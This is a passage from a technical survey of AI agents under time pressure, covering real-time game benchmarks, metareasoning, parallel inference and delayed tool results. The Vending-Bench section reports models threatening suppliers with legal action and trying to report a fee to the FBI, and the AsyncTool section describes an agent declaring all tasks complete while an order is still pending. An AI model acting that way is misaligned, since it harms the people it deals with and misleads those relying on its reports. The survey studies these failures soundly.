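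Scores in games between models can understate this loss, because time pressure hurts every player. On the level where four agents fight each other, Gemini-3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.82 to 0.54 at the faster speed, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Even a policy that picks random actions scored a little better when its opponents had less time.

### What a paused test leaves out

Most tests of agents pause the world while the agent thinks. Wang and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for groups of agents. Seven wait for the model at every step, and the eighth does so partly. In a test that always waits, an agent gets the same score whether it answers in one second or ten minutes, so a method that improves its decisions appears to have no downside, however slow it is.

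Wang and colleagues added a memory and several rounds of reasoning per decision to Gemini-3.1 Pro, which raised its median time per decision from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. On the cooperative level, where four agents work together, the additions helped a lot when the game paused for each decision, barely helped when each game step lasted 250 milliseconds, and made the agent worse when each step lasted 40 milliseconds. The same additions still helped the much faster Qwen-3.5 9B in real time. A developer who ran only the turn-based test would have adopted them for both models.

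Pausing the world while an agent thinks matters less when the world changes slowly. Wang and colleagues made two other simulated environments, for building and cooking, run in real time and tested Gemini-3.1 Pro in them at 40 milliseconds per step. Its success rate fell from 45% to 40% in building and stayed at 55% in cooking, whereas in ROAR it fell from 70% to 5%. A paused test can therefore be fair, but confirming that requires a test in real time.

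### Seconds or tokens?

Both benchmarks measure thinking time in seconds. The Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of games for language models, instead measures it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. The game moves forward after a fixed number of tokens.

A token clock gives the same result on any hardware, so other researchers can repeat the test years later. Results measured in seconds are harder to reproduce because, as Wang and colleagues warn, network conditions, server load and the provider's routing all affect how long a commercial model takes. They gave each agent its own account and reported their connection speed, but a provider can still change its servers the next day, so a score in seconds applies to a model on a particular service at a particular time.

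But counting tokens leaves out much of what matters in deployment. In ROAR, every model answers with a list of seven numbers, so the models probably write similar numbers of tokens. They would be about equally fast on a token clock, even though Gemini-3.1 Pro takes about 50 times as long as Gemma-4 E4B. A token clock also excludes the time a model spends reading its input. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1 Pro depth and sound data as well as the image and text, its median time rose from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds. The extra data slightly improved its scores in the turn-based game and gave almost no benefit in real time.

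Tokens are therefore the better unit for studying how long a model should reason, and seconds are better for deciding whether a product will meet its deadlines. Wang and colleagues' artificial delays have some of the advantages of both, because the researchers control the delay but still measure it in real time.

### Can more hardware remove the loss?

Faster hardware helps by shortening each computation. Adding hardware of the same speed can also help, but only with part of the problem.

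Suppose a model needs 1 second to choose an action in a world that steps every 0.1 seconds. One copy of the model acts at every tenth step. If ten copies start 0.1 seconds apart, the first observes the world at 0.0 seconds and acts at 1.0, the second observes it at 0.1 and acts at 1.1, and so on. From 1.0 seconds onward, the agent acts at every step, but each action is still based on an observation that is ten steps old.

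Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues propose this method in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*. The copies have to start at different times, because if all ten started together, they would finish together and nine of the ten actions would be wasted. Computation times vary in practice, so one version of the method keeps the actions evenly spaced by making every copy wait until the longest computation time seen so far has passed before it acts. A second version spaces the copies by the average time, which needs fewer copies but makes the intervals less regular.

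Riemer and colleagues also prove how the loss divides up. Let m be the time between steps of the world, c the time the model needs to choose an action, and i the time between the agent's actions. They measure regret against the best policy that acts at every step without delay. Over T seconds, the regret is the sum of three parts, which in the worst case grow as follows:

- **Learning:** at least in proportion to √(T/i). An agent in a paused world also pays this, and the average loss per second shrinks over time.
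- **Inaction:** in proportion to (T/i) × (i − m)/m, which is the number of steps without an action from the agent.
- **Delay:** at least in proportion to (T/i) × (1 − pⁿ), where n is c/m rounded up, the number of steps that pass during one computation.

The number p measures how predictable the world is. Each state-action pair has a most likely next state, and p is the smallest probability of that next state across all pairs.

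In the example, a single copy misses nine steps every second. If doing nothing is always the wrong choice, this loss persists however well the agent learns. Ten staggered copies reduce i to 0.1 seconds, which makes the inaction term zero, but n is still 10. If p is 1, the delay causes no loss. If p is 0.99, the factor 1 − pⁿ is about 0.10, and if p is 0.9, it is about 0.65. More copies can't reduce this factor because they don't shorten any single computation.

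Experiments by Riemer and colleagues fit this division. They ran Game Boy games at their normal speed of about 60 frames per second. In Pokémon Blue, a network with 100 million parameters could act only once every 70 frames when a single copy alternated between computing and learning. The staggered version won battles and caught Pokémon faster. The two made similar progress per action, so the gain came from acting more often. Staggering helped less with smaller networks, which already acted every five to eight frames in a game that can take 17 frames to respond.

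Tetris, unlike Pokémon, doesn't wait for the player. Single-copy agents with a million parameters or more played it no better than random, while staggered agents did much better. According to Mila's summary of the work, the staggered agents' performance still declined as the models grew, because of the remaining delay. Tests on three Atari games showed that predictability also matters. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, agents beat human scores despite large delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves at random, they had great difficulty reaching human level.

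These results have limitations. The largest network had a billion parameters and took about 600 frames, or ten seconds, to choose an action. For Tetris, Riemer and colleagues measured this delay and applied it to a small network, so that differences in learning speed would not affect the comparison. The result therefore shows the effect of a huge model's delay but not the quality of its decisions. They used a similar procedure for Atari. Play in Pokémon and Tetris was also well below human level, and Riemer and colleagues speculate that delay would do more harm to more intricate, human-level play.

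The hardware requirements are also considerable. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the computation time, and each copy in the experiments had its own processor core. Copies that share a graphics chip would compete for memory, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

Staggering also makes it harder to keep track of pending actions. When a copy starts computing, the other nine haven't yet chosen the actions that will come before its own, so it can't include them in an augmented state. Several copies may then correct the same error. A language-model agent could order ten cabs instead of one, and even one duplicate order would count as a failure on Gaia2. The method is better suited to games and motors, where an extra action usually does little harm, than to purchases and messages.

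*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same institute, addresses the age of the observations. A neural network computes in layers, each of which uses the output of the one before. If a network has five layers and the world advances two steps while each one computes, an observation takes ten steps to pass through. All five layers can work at once on successive observations, as on an assembly line, so the network produces an action every two steps, but each action is still based on an observation ten steps old.

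Their remedy is to add shortcuts, called temporal skip connections, that carry the newest observation past most of the layers. It then reaches the output after two steps, while older observations still go through the full network. This reduces the exponent n in the delay term from 10 to 2, so with p = 0.9 the factor 1 − pⁿ falls from 0.65 to 0.19. The drawback is that the newest observation gets only one layer of processing. The network also receives its own recent actions as input, which it needs for the augmented state.

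In several simulated walking tasks, this network did as well as one that computed instantly. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, its return was about 7,900, compared with about 11,700 for the instant network. When Anokin and colleagues trained it to copy a successful policy that had no delay, it still reached only about 7,600, so the limit seems to come from the network's design rather than from how it learned. On six simplified Atari games, it scored about half as much as an agent without delay.

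Mila's summary presents the two methods as complementary, since staggering lets an agent act more often and shortcuts let it act on more recent observations. It is unclear whether the shortcuts would work in a large language model. Anokin and colleagues tested networks of at most five layers, while a large language model has dozens and runs through all of them for every token. A shortcut past the layers would also not remove the time spent writing out the reasoning, which is what made GPT-5 miss its deadlines.

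## Can an agent learn when to stop thinking and act?

On Gaia2's simulated phone, more reasoning helped GPT-5 with long tasks but made it miss deadlines. No single reasoning setting suits both long tasks and urgent ones, so the agent has to judge in each situation whether more thinking is worth the delay.

### What is another second of thought worth?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard answer in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning means reasoning about how to reason. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a computation can be expected to improve the agent's decision, minus what the computation costs:

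VOC(c, b) = E[ max U(a | b′) ] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe after computation c, and U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under belief b. Each maximum is over the available actions. The agent runs the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, then acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

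Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agent acts now and 0.9 if it thinks first. Success is worth 1, and each second of delay subtracts 0.05. If thinking takes 4 seconds, the result is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is better than the 0.6 from acting now. If thinking takes 8 seconds, the result is worth only 0.5, so the agent should act at once. The two choices are equal when thinking takes 6 seconds.

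A computation that can't change the action has no benefit, however much the agent learns from it. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that can dig at one of three sites, where it may find gold, silver or copper. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2. Once a test has confirmed the silver, testing for copper wastes time, because the robot would choose the silver over the copper either way.

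So far the thinking has been all or nothing. An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer ready and improves it the longer it runs, so the agent can stop it whenever it likes. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed how to control systems made of several such algorithms. Suppose the same four seconds of thinking improve the answer gradually:

| Seconds of thinking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
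|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Cost of the time | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Net value | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The agent should stop after 2 seconds, because the third second adds 0.04 and costs 0.05.

In real-time tasks, the harm done by a delay usually varies with the situation. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of leading models on real-time problems, gives the example of Tetris. A model has time to compare placements while a piece is far above the stack, but as the piece comes down, it has to cut its thinking short to leave time for the moves. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes a drone that gravity pulls down while it plans. The drone can put effort into staying in place, or it can accept that it will be somewhere else when the plan is ready. The effect of taking longer to plan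 therefore depends partly on what the drone does in the meantime.

### Why the value is hard to estimate

An agent can't know exactly what a computation is worth before running it, so it has to estimate, and estimating also takes time. In the 4-second example, thinking gains 0.1 over acting at once, but the agent loses that whole gain if it first spends 2 seconds deciding whether to think.

An agent can save computation by estimating the benefit of only one more step of thinking. This estimate fails when an algorithm needs setup time before it improves anything, which Conitzer and Sandholm say is common. Suppose each second of thinking subtracts 0.05 from the agent's score, and the probability of success stays at 0.6 for three seconds, then jumps to 0.9 in the fourth. An agent that looks one second ahead expects to lose 0.05 and gain nothing, so it acts at once and scores 0.6 instead of the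 0.7 it would get after four seconds. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the single-step assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) is the gain from a computation and the best computations that could follow it, minus their total cost. This solves the setup problem, but the agent now has to plan its future computations, which is itself a sequential decision problem. *Selecting Computations* (2012) traces this view to Matheson's 1968 work.

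Conitzer and Sandholm proved that several versions of this planning problem are hard. One of their examples is a newspaper with delivery trucks in three cities and software that can improve each city's routes overnight. With 5 hours of computing time, the newspaper can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending 3 hours on one city and 2 on another. With 6 hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third city instead. Deciding whether any division of the time reaches a given saving is NP-complete, even if the newspaper knows in advance what each hour will yield. If the results of thinking are uncertain, just choosing which option to examine first is NP-hard.

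These are worst cases. The newspaper's problem becomes easy if each hour, from the start, brings less than the one before. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* also found that the general problem for MDPs is at most polynomially harder than solving the MDP with a method that ignores thinking time, but it judged the optimal solution impractical and used approximations. Builders of language-model agents mostly avoid the calculation. They fix the thinking time before the agent starts, let a second process act while the agent thinks, or train the agent until it has good habits.

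### Three games on a token clock

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to compare such designs. It has three games:

- In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it.
- In Snake, the player steers a snake towards apples that vanish after a while. Each apple makes the snake longer, and a long snake traps itself more easily.
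- In Overcooked, the player makes onion soup with a partner, a script that picks its own jobs at random.

Freeway, Snake and Overcooked all run on the gym's token clock. If the agent has no action ready when a step ends, the game uses a default. The player in Freeway and Snake keeps moving in the same direction, and the cook in Overcooked stands still. Continuing to move can be worse than standing still. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) shows Mario, still following his last command, running into an enemy while the model is deciding whether to jump.

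Wen and colleagues used steps of 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens and three levels of difficulty. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's servers took about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the shortest steps lasted around three minutes. The agents were still under time pressure because of how much a reasoning model writes before it acts.

### A fixed budget

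The simplest remedy is to cap the number of tokens per action. But a chain of thought that stops in the middle often contains no answer, so a language model's reasoning isn't an anytime algorithm. Budget forcing deals with this by ending the reasoning at the cap and making the model answer immediately.

Capping the model's reasoning worked badly for Wen and colleagues. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged a score of 0.01 over the three games at medium difficulty, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, averaged 0.39. R1 mostly produced a useful action only when its reasoning ended before the cap. A cap that suits one game can also fail in another. In a separate run with a cap of 8,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.66 in Overcooked, up from 0 with the smaller cap, but it still scored 0 in Freeway.

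Gemini-2.5-Flash has a built-in budget setting, so crude truncation can't fully explain the result. In Freeway it scored 0.93 with a budget of 32,000 tokens, 0.76 with 16,000, 0.09 with 8,000 and 0.00 with 4,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12 at every speed, so the two smallest budgets were worse than no thinking at all. The model also often exceeded its budget. Even if it hadn't, a fixed budget would allow as much thought for a Tetris piece at the top of the screen as for one about to land.

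### A fast model beside a slow one

Wen and colleagues' own design, AgileThinker, runs two models at once:

1. R1 reasons about the board as it was when it started, and carries on through as many game steps as it needs.
2. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the latest board along with whatever R1 has written so far.
3. V3 chooses one action before the step ends. Its prompt warns that R1's guidance may be out of date and tells it to use the guidance as a reference.

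V3 can choose an action from R1's unfinished reasoning, so R1 works something like an anytime algorithm. In one game of Snake, V3 alone went for the nearest apple and was bound to crash three steps later. R1 alone identified the trap, but its reasoning was still based on the board from two steps earlier. In AgileThinker, V3 used R1's unfinished analysis and headed for a safer apple.

The table shows average scores over the three games at medium difficulty.

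| Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 alone | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| R1, capped at 4,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| R1, planning several moves ahead | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| R1, writing a program that plays | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AgileThinker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

R1's long plans are excellent when the game is slow but nearly worthless when it's fast. V3 always acts in time but does badly in hard games. At 8,000 tokens per step, V3's average score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Having R1 write a program helped mainly in Freeway, which a simple search can solve. AgileThinker also scored highest in all three games when Wen and colleagues measured time with a real clock instead of tokens and allowed six minutes per step.

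AgileThinker did not beat the single-model agents in every test, although Wen and colleagues say it does so consistently. At 4,000 tokens per step, V3 alone did better in Snake (0.48 against 0.42). When they repeated the test on the hard level with DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, with thinking on in one and off in the other, the fast model alone was slightly ahead in Freeway and Overcooked at the highest pressure. Under enough pressure, the slow model's advice apparently isn't worth the time it takes to read.

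AgileThinker also still has a fixed budget, because someone has to decide how much of each step to reserve for V3. With 8,000-token steps, the best amount was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. V3 also needs access to R1's reasoning, and many commercial models don't expose theirs. With Gemini, Wen and colleagues could pass on only the finished plans. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, this scored 0.26, which is still low but better than 0.12 for the fast mode alone and 0.05 for the slow mode alone.

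*The World Won't Wait* uses a slow model's reasoning to improve a fast model's decisions so that the agent never has to wait for the slow model during play.

### Training under time pressure

In AgileThinker, the designer sets the ratio of thinking to acting. Schneider and colleagues wanted the model to choose this ratio itself, and they call their approach real-time reasoning training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with about 4 billion parameters, on Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game much like Freeway. They changed ordinary reasoning training in three ways.

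The model trains in the real-time loop, where the board changes after a set number of tokens and an empty action, NULL, fills any step the model misses. Its reasoning has no length limit, but if it thinks for too long or moves carelessly, its player gets hit by a car and it earns less reward.

Schneider and colleagues also insert each new board into the middle of the model's reasoning as soon as the game produces it, instead of waiting until the model has acted. The model then continues with both its earlier reasoning and the new board in its context, and can drop a plan that no longer works.

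Finally, the game speeds up during training so that the model can learn to play well before it has to act quickly. The board initially changes every 1,600 tokens, and this interval shrinks by a constant proportion every 40 training steps until it reaches the target at step 640. For a target of 50 tokens, each cut is about 20%.

Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time to see what each contributes. The table shows the share of the possible reward the model earned in Snake. In the held-out task, which the model never saw in training, the snake has to eat numbered items in order.

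| Training | Trained tasks, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 | Held-out task, 200 tokens | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + game runs in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

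Practice in real time makes the biggest difference, about 48 percentage points on average. New observations help a lot at 200 tokens per change, but very little at higher speeds until the gradual speeding-up is added. The held-out task falls behind in that last row, where the speeding-up raises the score at 50 tokens per change from 0.60 to 0.85 on the trained tasks but only from 0.57 to 0.60 on the held-out task. Each row builds on the one above, so the table doesn't include a test of the speeding-up without the new observations.

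### Failing by inaction and failing by wrong action

Schneider and colleagues also sorted the failures into two types. In a failure by inaction, which they call a real-time error, the world changes before the agent acts, as when a car hits a frog that is still thinking. In a failure by wrong action, which they call a logic error, the agent reasons incorrectly about what it can see and makes a bad move. The ticket purchase at 58 euros fits neither type neatly, because the assistant did act, and it reasoned correctly about an outdated page.

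The table covers the held-out Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. The fixed-budget agent had to act before every board change, including during training. All figures are percentages of games.

| Tokens per change | Agent | Failed by inaction | Failed by wrong action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Trained in a game that waits | 50.8 | 0.0 | 49.2 |
| 400 | Fixed budget | 0.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 |
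| 400 | Real-time reasoning training | 3.4 | 2.0 | 94.6 |
| 200 | Trained in a game that waits | 92.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 200 | Fixed budget | 0.0 | 72.2 | 27.8 |
| 200 | Real-time reasoning training | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91.8 |
| 100 | Trained in a game that waits | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | Fixed budget | 0.0 | 72.7 | 27.3 |
| 100 | Real-time reasoning training | 11.6 | 0.1 | 88.3 |
| 50 | Trained in a game that waits | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
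| 50 | Fixed budget | 0.0 | 75.8 | 24.2 |
| 50 | Real-time reasoning training | 19.0 | 11.7 | 69.3 |

At the highest pressure, the agent from the waiting game loses every game because it acts too late, even though it makes no wrong moves. The fixed-budget agent is never late but makes wrong moves in 75.8% of games. The new method sometimes fails in each of these ways, but it wins 69.3% of games. At 400 tokens, though, the fixed-budget agent does slightly better than the new method. Its performance collapses between 400 and 200 tokens, much as Gemini's did in Freeway, where the budget was ample at one setting and far too small at the next.

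AgileThinker earned an average of 18% of the possible reward on held-out tasks in this study, compared with 83% for the new method and 61% for the fixed budget. The test conditions put AgileThinker at a disadvantage. It used a 4B model that had trained only in games that wait for the agent to act, and it had at most 400 tokens per board change, a tenth of the smallest allowance in Wen and colleagues' own tests.

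The evidence for real-time training is also narrow. It comes from one 4B model in two-dimensional games with a handful of possible moves. Time is measured in generated tokens, so reading takes no time, which favours a method that gives the model a new board every 50 tokens. Gradually speeding up the world during training requires control over its speed, which a developer has only in a simulator. The schedule also ended at the test speed, so the results don't show how well a single trained agent would cope with a speed it hadn't been prepared for. They do show that a model can learn to shorten its reasoning without becoming careless, which truncation didn't achieve.

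### Acting in the middle of a thought, without retraining

Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* that existing models can observe and act while they reason, if the software around them allows it. Their framework, AsyncLLM, works on the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the model has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token.

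Normally the cache is one long sequence. AsyncLLM divides it into blocks and runs several generation processes at once, all with the same model. Each process writes to its own block and has a view, which is an ordered list of the blocks it can read. For example, one process can reason in its block while another, whose view includes that block, summarizes the reasoning for the user, without the two sending each other text. When a new image or message arrives, the program encodes it in a block that the reasoning process can read, and the next token can take it into account.

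The difficulty is that stored results depend on where a token stands in the text, and the same block may stand in different places in different views. In attention layers, where the model compares the current token with earlier ones, the comparison depends only on the distance between them. AsyncLLM can therefore store every block as if it began at position zero and adjust only the current token's side of the comparison. Other layers keep a running summary S of the text so far. A block changes this summary to SA + B, where the matrices A and B depend on what the block contains. For block L followed by block R, the result is

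(S·A_L + B_L)·A_R + B_R

so the program can rearrange blocks by multiplying a few matrices instead of reading the text again. If two processes write while reading each other's blocks, the resulting cache doesn't correspond to any text that a model could have read from start to finish. The Qwen models in the experiments coped with this without extra training.

Yakushev and colleagues used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, for a test with actions. The player has to collect health packs in one scenario and get through a corridor full of enemies in the other. A background process chooses a course of action, such as turning right until the player is aiming at the rightmost enemy. A faster process turns this into a move for each frame by filling in a prepared sentence about the next action, which can take as little as one pass through the model.

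Yakushev and colleagues compared the AsyncLLM agent with one that wrote a short paragraph before every move and one that used only the prepared sentence. Across 100 games per setting, the AsyncLLM agent reacted much faster than the agent that wrote first, and it kept the benefit of reasoning. They measured the delay in passes through the model, which has the same drawback as a token clock. They present the result as a basic capability, not as strong play. They also let the model write its own arrangement of processes, which worked well for collecting health packs and less well in the corridor.

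A test on system logs gives a better idea of how much accuracy the agent loses by being faster. The agent had to spot problems such as memory leaks in 34 streams of log messages. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary agent that read each stream to the end was right on 62% of the streams and needed about 8,450 passes. The AsyncLLM agent was right on 56%, a difference of two streams, and needed about 3,840 passes. On average, it answered after 55% of the messages. An ordinary agent that could answer early answered at about the same point but was right on only 47% of the streams.

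All these agents had an extra instruction to ignore unrelated issues and keep their reasoning short. Without it, the model thought so long about irrelevant messages that it fell behind the stream, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. An agent that thinks and acts at the same time therefore still needs to know when to stop thinking. Yakushev and colleagues acknowledge that this setup also creates a new risk, because the fast process can carry out a harmful action before the slower reasoning process can identify the harm. In Doom, the player loses some health, but an agent with a payment tool may not be able to undo the action.

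## How should an agent handle tool results that arrive late?

A web search takes a few seconds, a software test may take minutes, and a delivery takes days. If an agent can act again before the result arrives, it faces delayed feedback and has to decide what to do in the meantime. Waiting wastes time, but if the agent carries on, it may act on an assumption about the missing result, a mistake language models have often made.

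### Guessing a result before it arrives

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 19 language models on 712 cases with slow tools. Each case gives the agent two or three unrelated tasks at once, and the agent makes one tool call per turn. A slow tool first returns a message that it is still running and delivers its result later, so the agent can work on another task while it waits.

In one case, the agent has to find the ticker symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, check the share price and buy 20 shares. It also has to create a folder named "Projects" in its workspace. A correct run goes like this:

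1. The agent requests the ticker symbol. The program replies that the lookup is running.
2. The agent switches tasks and opens the workspace. The program now delivers the symbol, ALPH.
3. The agent requests the price of ALPH. The program confirms that the workspace is open.
4. The agent creates the folder, and the price arrives.
5. The agent orders the shares.

In a failed run, the agent requested the symbol and then immediately asked for the price of "ATGL", a symbol it had made up. Its context showed the pending call and a message that the lookup was still running, so it had the information an augmented state would provide. It still acted as if the result had arrived.

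Weaker models often continued before a needed result had returned, sometimes inventing arguments for the next call. Some agents forgot a task, usually an earlier one in the list. This was more common with three tasks than with two, and it almost disappeared in models with around 70 billion parameters. Other agents mixed up the tools for different tasks, for example booking a flight when they should have continued processing data.

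GPT-4.1 had the best overall score, 38.06%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32.44%. GPT-5 scored 31.32%. A case counts as a success only if every task in it succeeds, so these scores are lower than the models' success rates on individual tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of individual tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete about 36% of whole cases at that rate.

Measuring how much the delay itself hurts performance requires comparing the same cases with and without it. Shi and colleagues' detailed results allow this for three open models. The table shows the percentage of cases each model completed.

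| Model | Two tasks, no delay | Two tasks, delay | Three tasks, no delay | Three tasks, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 20.6 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 21.4 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 3.3 |

The delay reduced these models' successes by between about a third and 70%. The models are all weak by current standards, and the reduction could be smaller for a strong model.

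A delay of two turns lowered most scores further. GPT-4.1 fell to 26.40%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 fell by about half, from 28.93% to 14.61%. But Qwen-Max rose from 25.56% to 30.76%, which is hard to explain and suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. The longer delay also creates a problem that has little to do with understanding time, because the prompt requires one function call per turn and offers no way to wait. With two tasks and a two-turn delay, the agent can run out of safe calls. The scoring tolerates extra calls that change nothing, so the agent could fill a turn with a harmless lookup, but it has to work that out itself.

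An example of a successful run in the prompt helped some models. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 1.26% to 6.74%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 31.04% to 34.55%.

Even in the correct run above, which Shi and colleagues present as a model solution, the agent announces that all tasks are complete while the share order is still pending. With a real broker, the order could fail after the agent had stopped monitoring it.

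### Food that cooks and orders that ship

An earlier benchmark, *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents make good use of waiting time. It put language models in a simulated kitchen, where a good cook cuts the lettuce while the burger is on the stove. GPT-4o, running in the ReAct loop, succeeded in 47% of attempts at tasks where every action finishes immediately, and in 11% of attempts at tasks where cooking takes time.

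That gap overstates the effect of the delay, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. Only the tasks with delays include soup and fried food, and their longest recipe needs 82 steps, compared with 63 for those without. The first three tasks in each set are more alike, since the delayed versions use the same ingredients plus one that needs cooking or frying. On these, GPT-4o succeeded in 77% of attempts without delays and 30% with them, although the delayed versions also needed more steps (28 on average instead of 16).

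In both sets, most failures came from breaking the kitchen's rules or misreading the goal. The agent also had to finish within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps, a limit that *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) raised to three times the minimum. In that paper, a newer model, Qwen3-235B, succeeded in 31% of attempts at the delayed tasks with ReAct and 82% with the paper's best graph-based planning method. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in planning, which better software around the same model can improve.

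Longer delays produced stranger failures in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which had language models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders goods from suppliers by email, and the goods arrive a few days later. The agent then receives an email confirming that they are in its storage, and it can instruct a second agent to stock the machine.

The typical failure began with the supplier's order confirmation, which included an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and sent the second agent to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. The first agent then concluded that something had gone badly wrong:

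- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed in one run. When the daily fee of $2 continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.
- o3-mini tried to find someone who could fix the problem. Later in the run it began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so none of them worked for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

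When an agent tried to restock before a delivery had arrived, checking again a few hours later would have solved the problem. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it noticed that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock. A lack of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns well, because the day a model's context filled up was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the day its sales stopped.

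Like the agent that invented "ATGL", the vending agents treated a prediction as an observation. The expected delivery date made it likely, but not certain, that the goods had arrived. An agent with a proper belief state would have kept some probability on "not yet" and raised it after the error, instead of treating the error as a crisis.

Later versions make delivery dates less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a full simulated year and adds late and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. *AutoVend* (2026) also describes an Arena version, in which several agents compete, each with one machine. Vending-Bench 2 scores only the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so the score measures overall performance but not how much the agent loses through late deliveries.

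One practical remedy is to keep pending orders in a database where the agent can look them up. In Project Vend, an AI agent called Claudius runs a real shop. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking suppliers, orders and deliveries. Anthropic thinks poor tools were a likely reason Claudius struggled in the first phase. Other tools, such as web search, improved at the same time, so the effect of the tracking system alone is unclear.

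### Stopping until the result arrives

Most tool-using agents avoid these errors by blocking, meaning the model generates nothing until the result is in its context. A blocking agent can't ask for the price of "ATGL", because it doesn't get another turn until it has read "ALPH". But blocking protects only against delays inside a call. Sending an order by email takes a moment, so the call returns long before the goods arrive.

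Blocking also stops the agent from responding to anything else. *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone call with a travel assistant that needs about 30 seconds to prepare an itinerary. If the caller asks about the weather in the meantime, a blocked assistant can't answer, so the caller has to wait or cancel the first request.

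Many models can request several tool calls in one turn, which the application then runs at the same time. This saves time when the calls are independent, but the model still can't continue until the slowest one returns. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that the interfaces for parallel calls leave the order of execution unclear. Some providers encourage developers to run the calls together but don't specify what happens if one fails or two conflict. Others provide sample code that runs the calls in order but don't require that order.

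Suppose a model makes two tool calls in one turn, one to create a folder and one to move a file into it. If the application starts both at once, the move can run first and fail. The calls were sensible, but whether they work depends on whether the application runs them in order, which the developer may have decided without noticing.

### How often should an agent check?

The application can use polling instead of blocking. It starts the call and returns control to the agent, which then checks for the result. Checking more often lets the agent learn of results sooner but takes more computing time and money.

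The best interval follows from three quantities. Let c be the cost of one check, r the average number of events per second, and h the cost of each second that an event goes unnoticed. An agent that checks every P seconds pays c/P per second for its checks. An event is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so it waits P/2 seconds on average. With r events per second, this lateness costs rhP/2 per second. The total is

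c/P + rhP/2

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to P to zero:

−c/P² + rh/2 = 0, so P = √(2c/(rh))

If one check is as undesirable as one second of lateness, and an event comes every 50 seconds on average, the best interval between checks is √(2/0.02) = 10 seconds.

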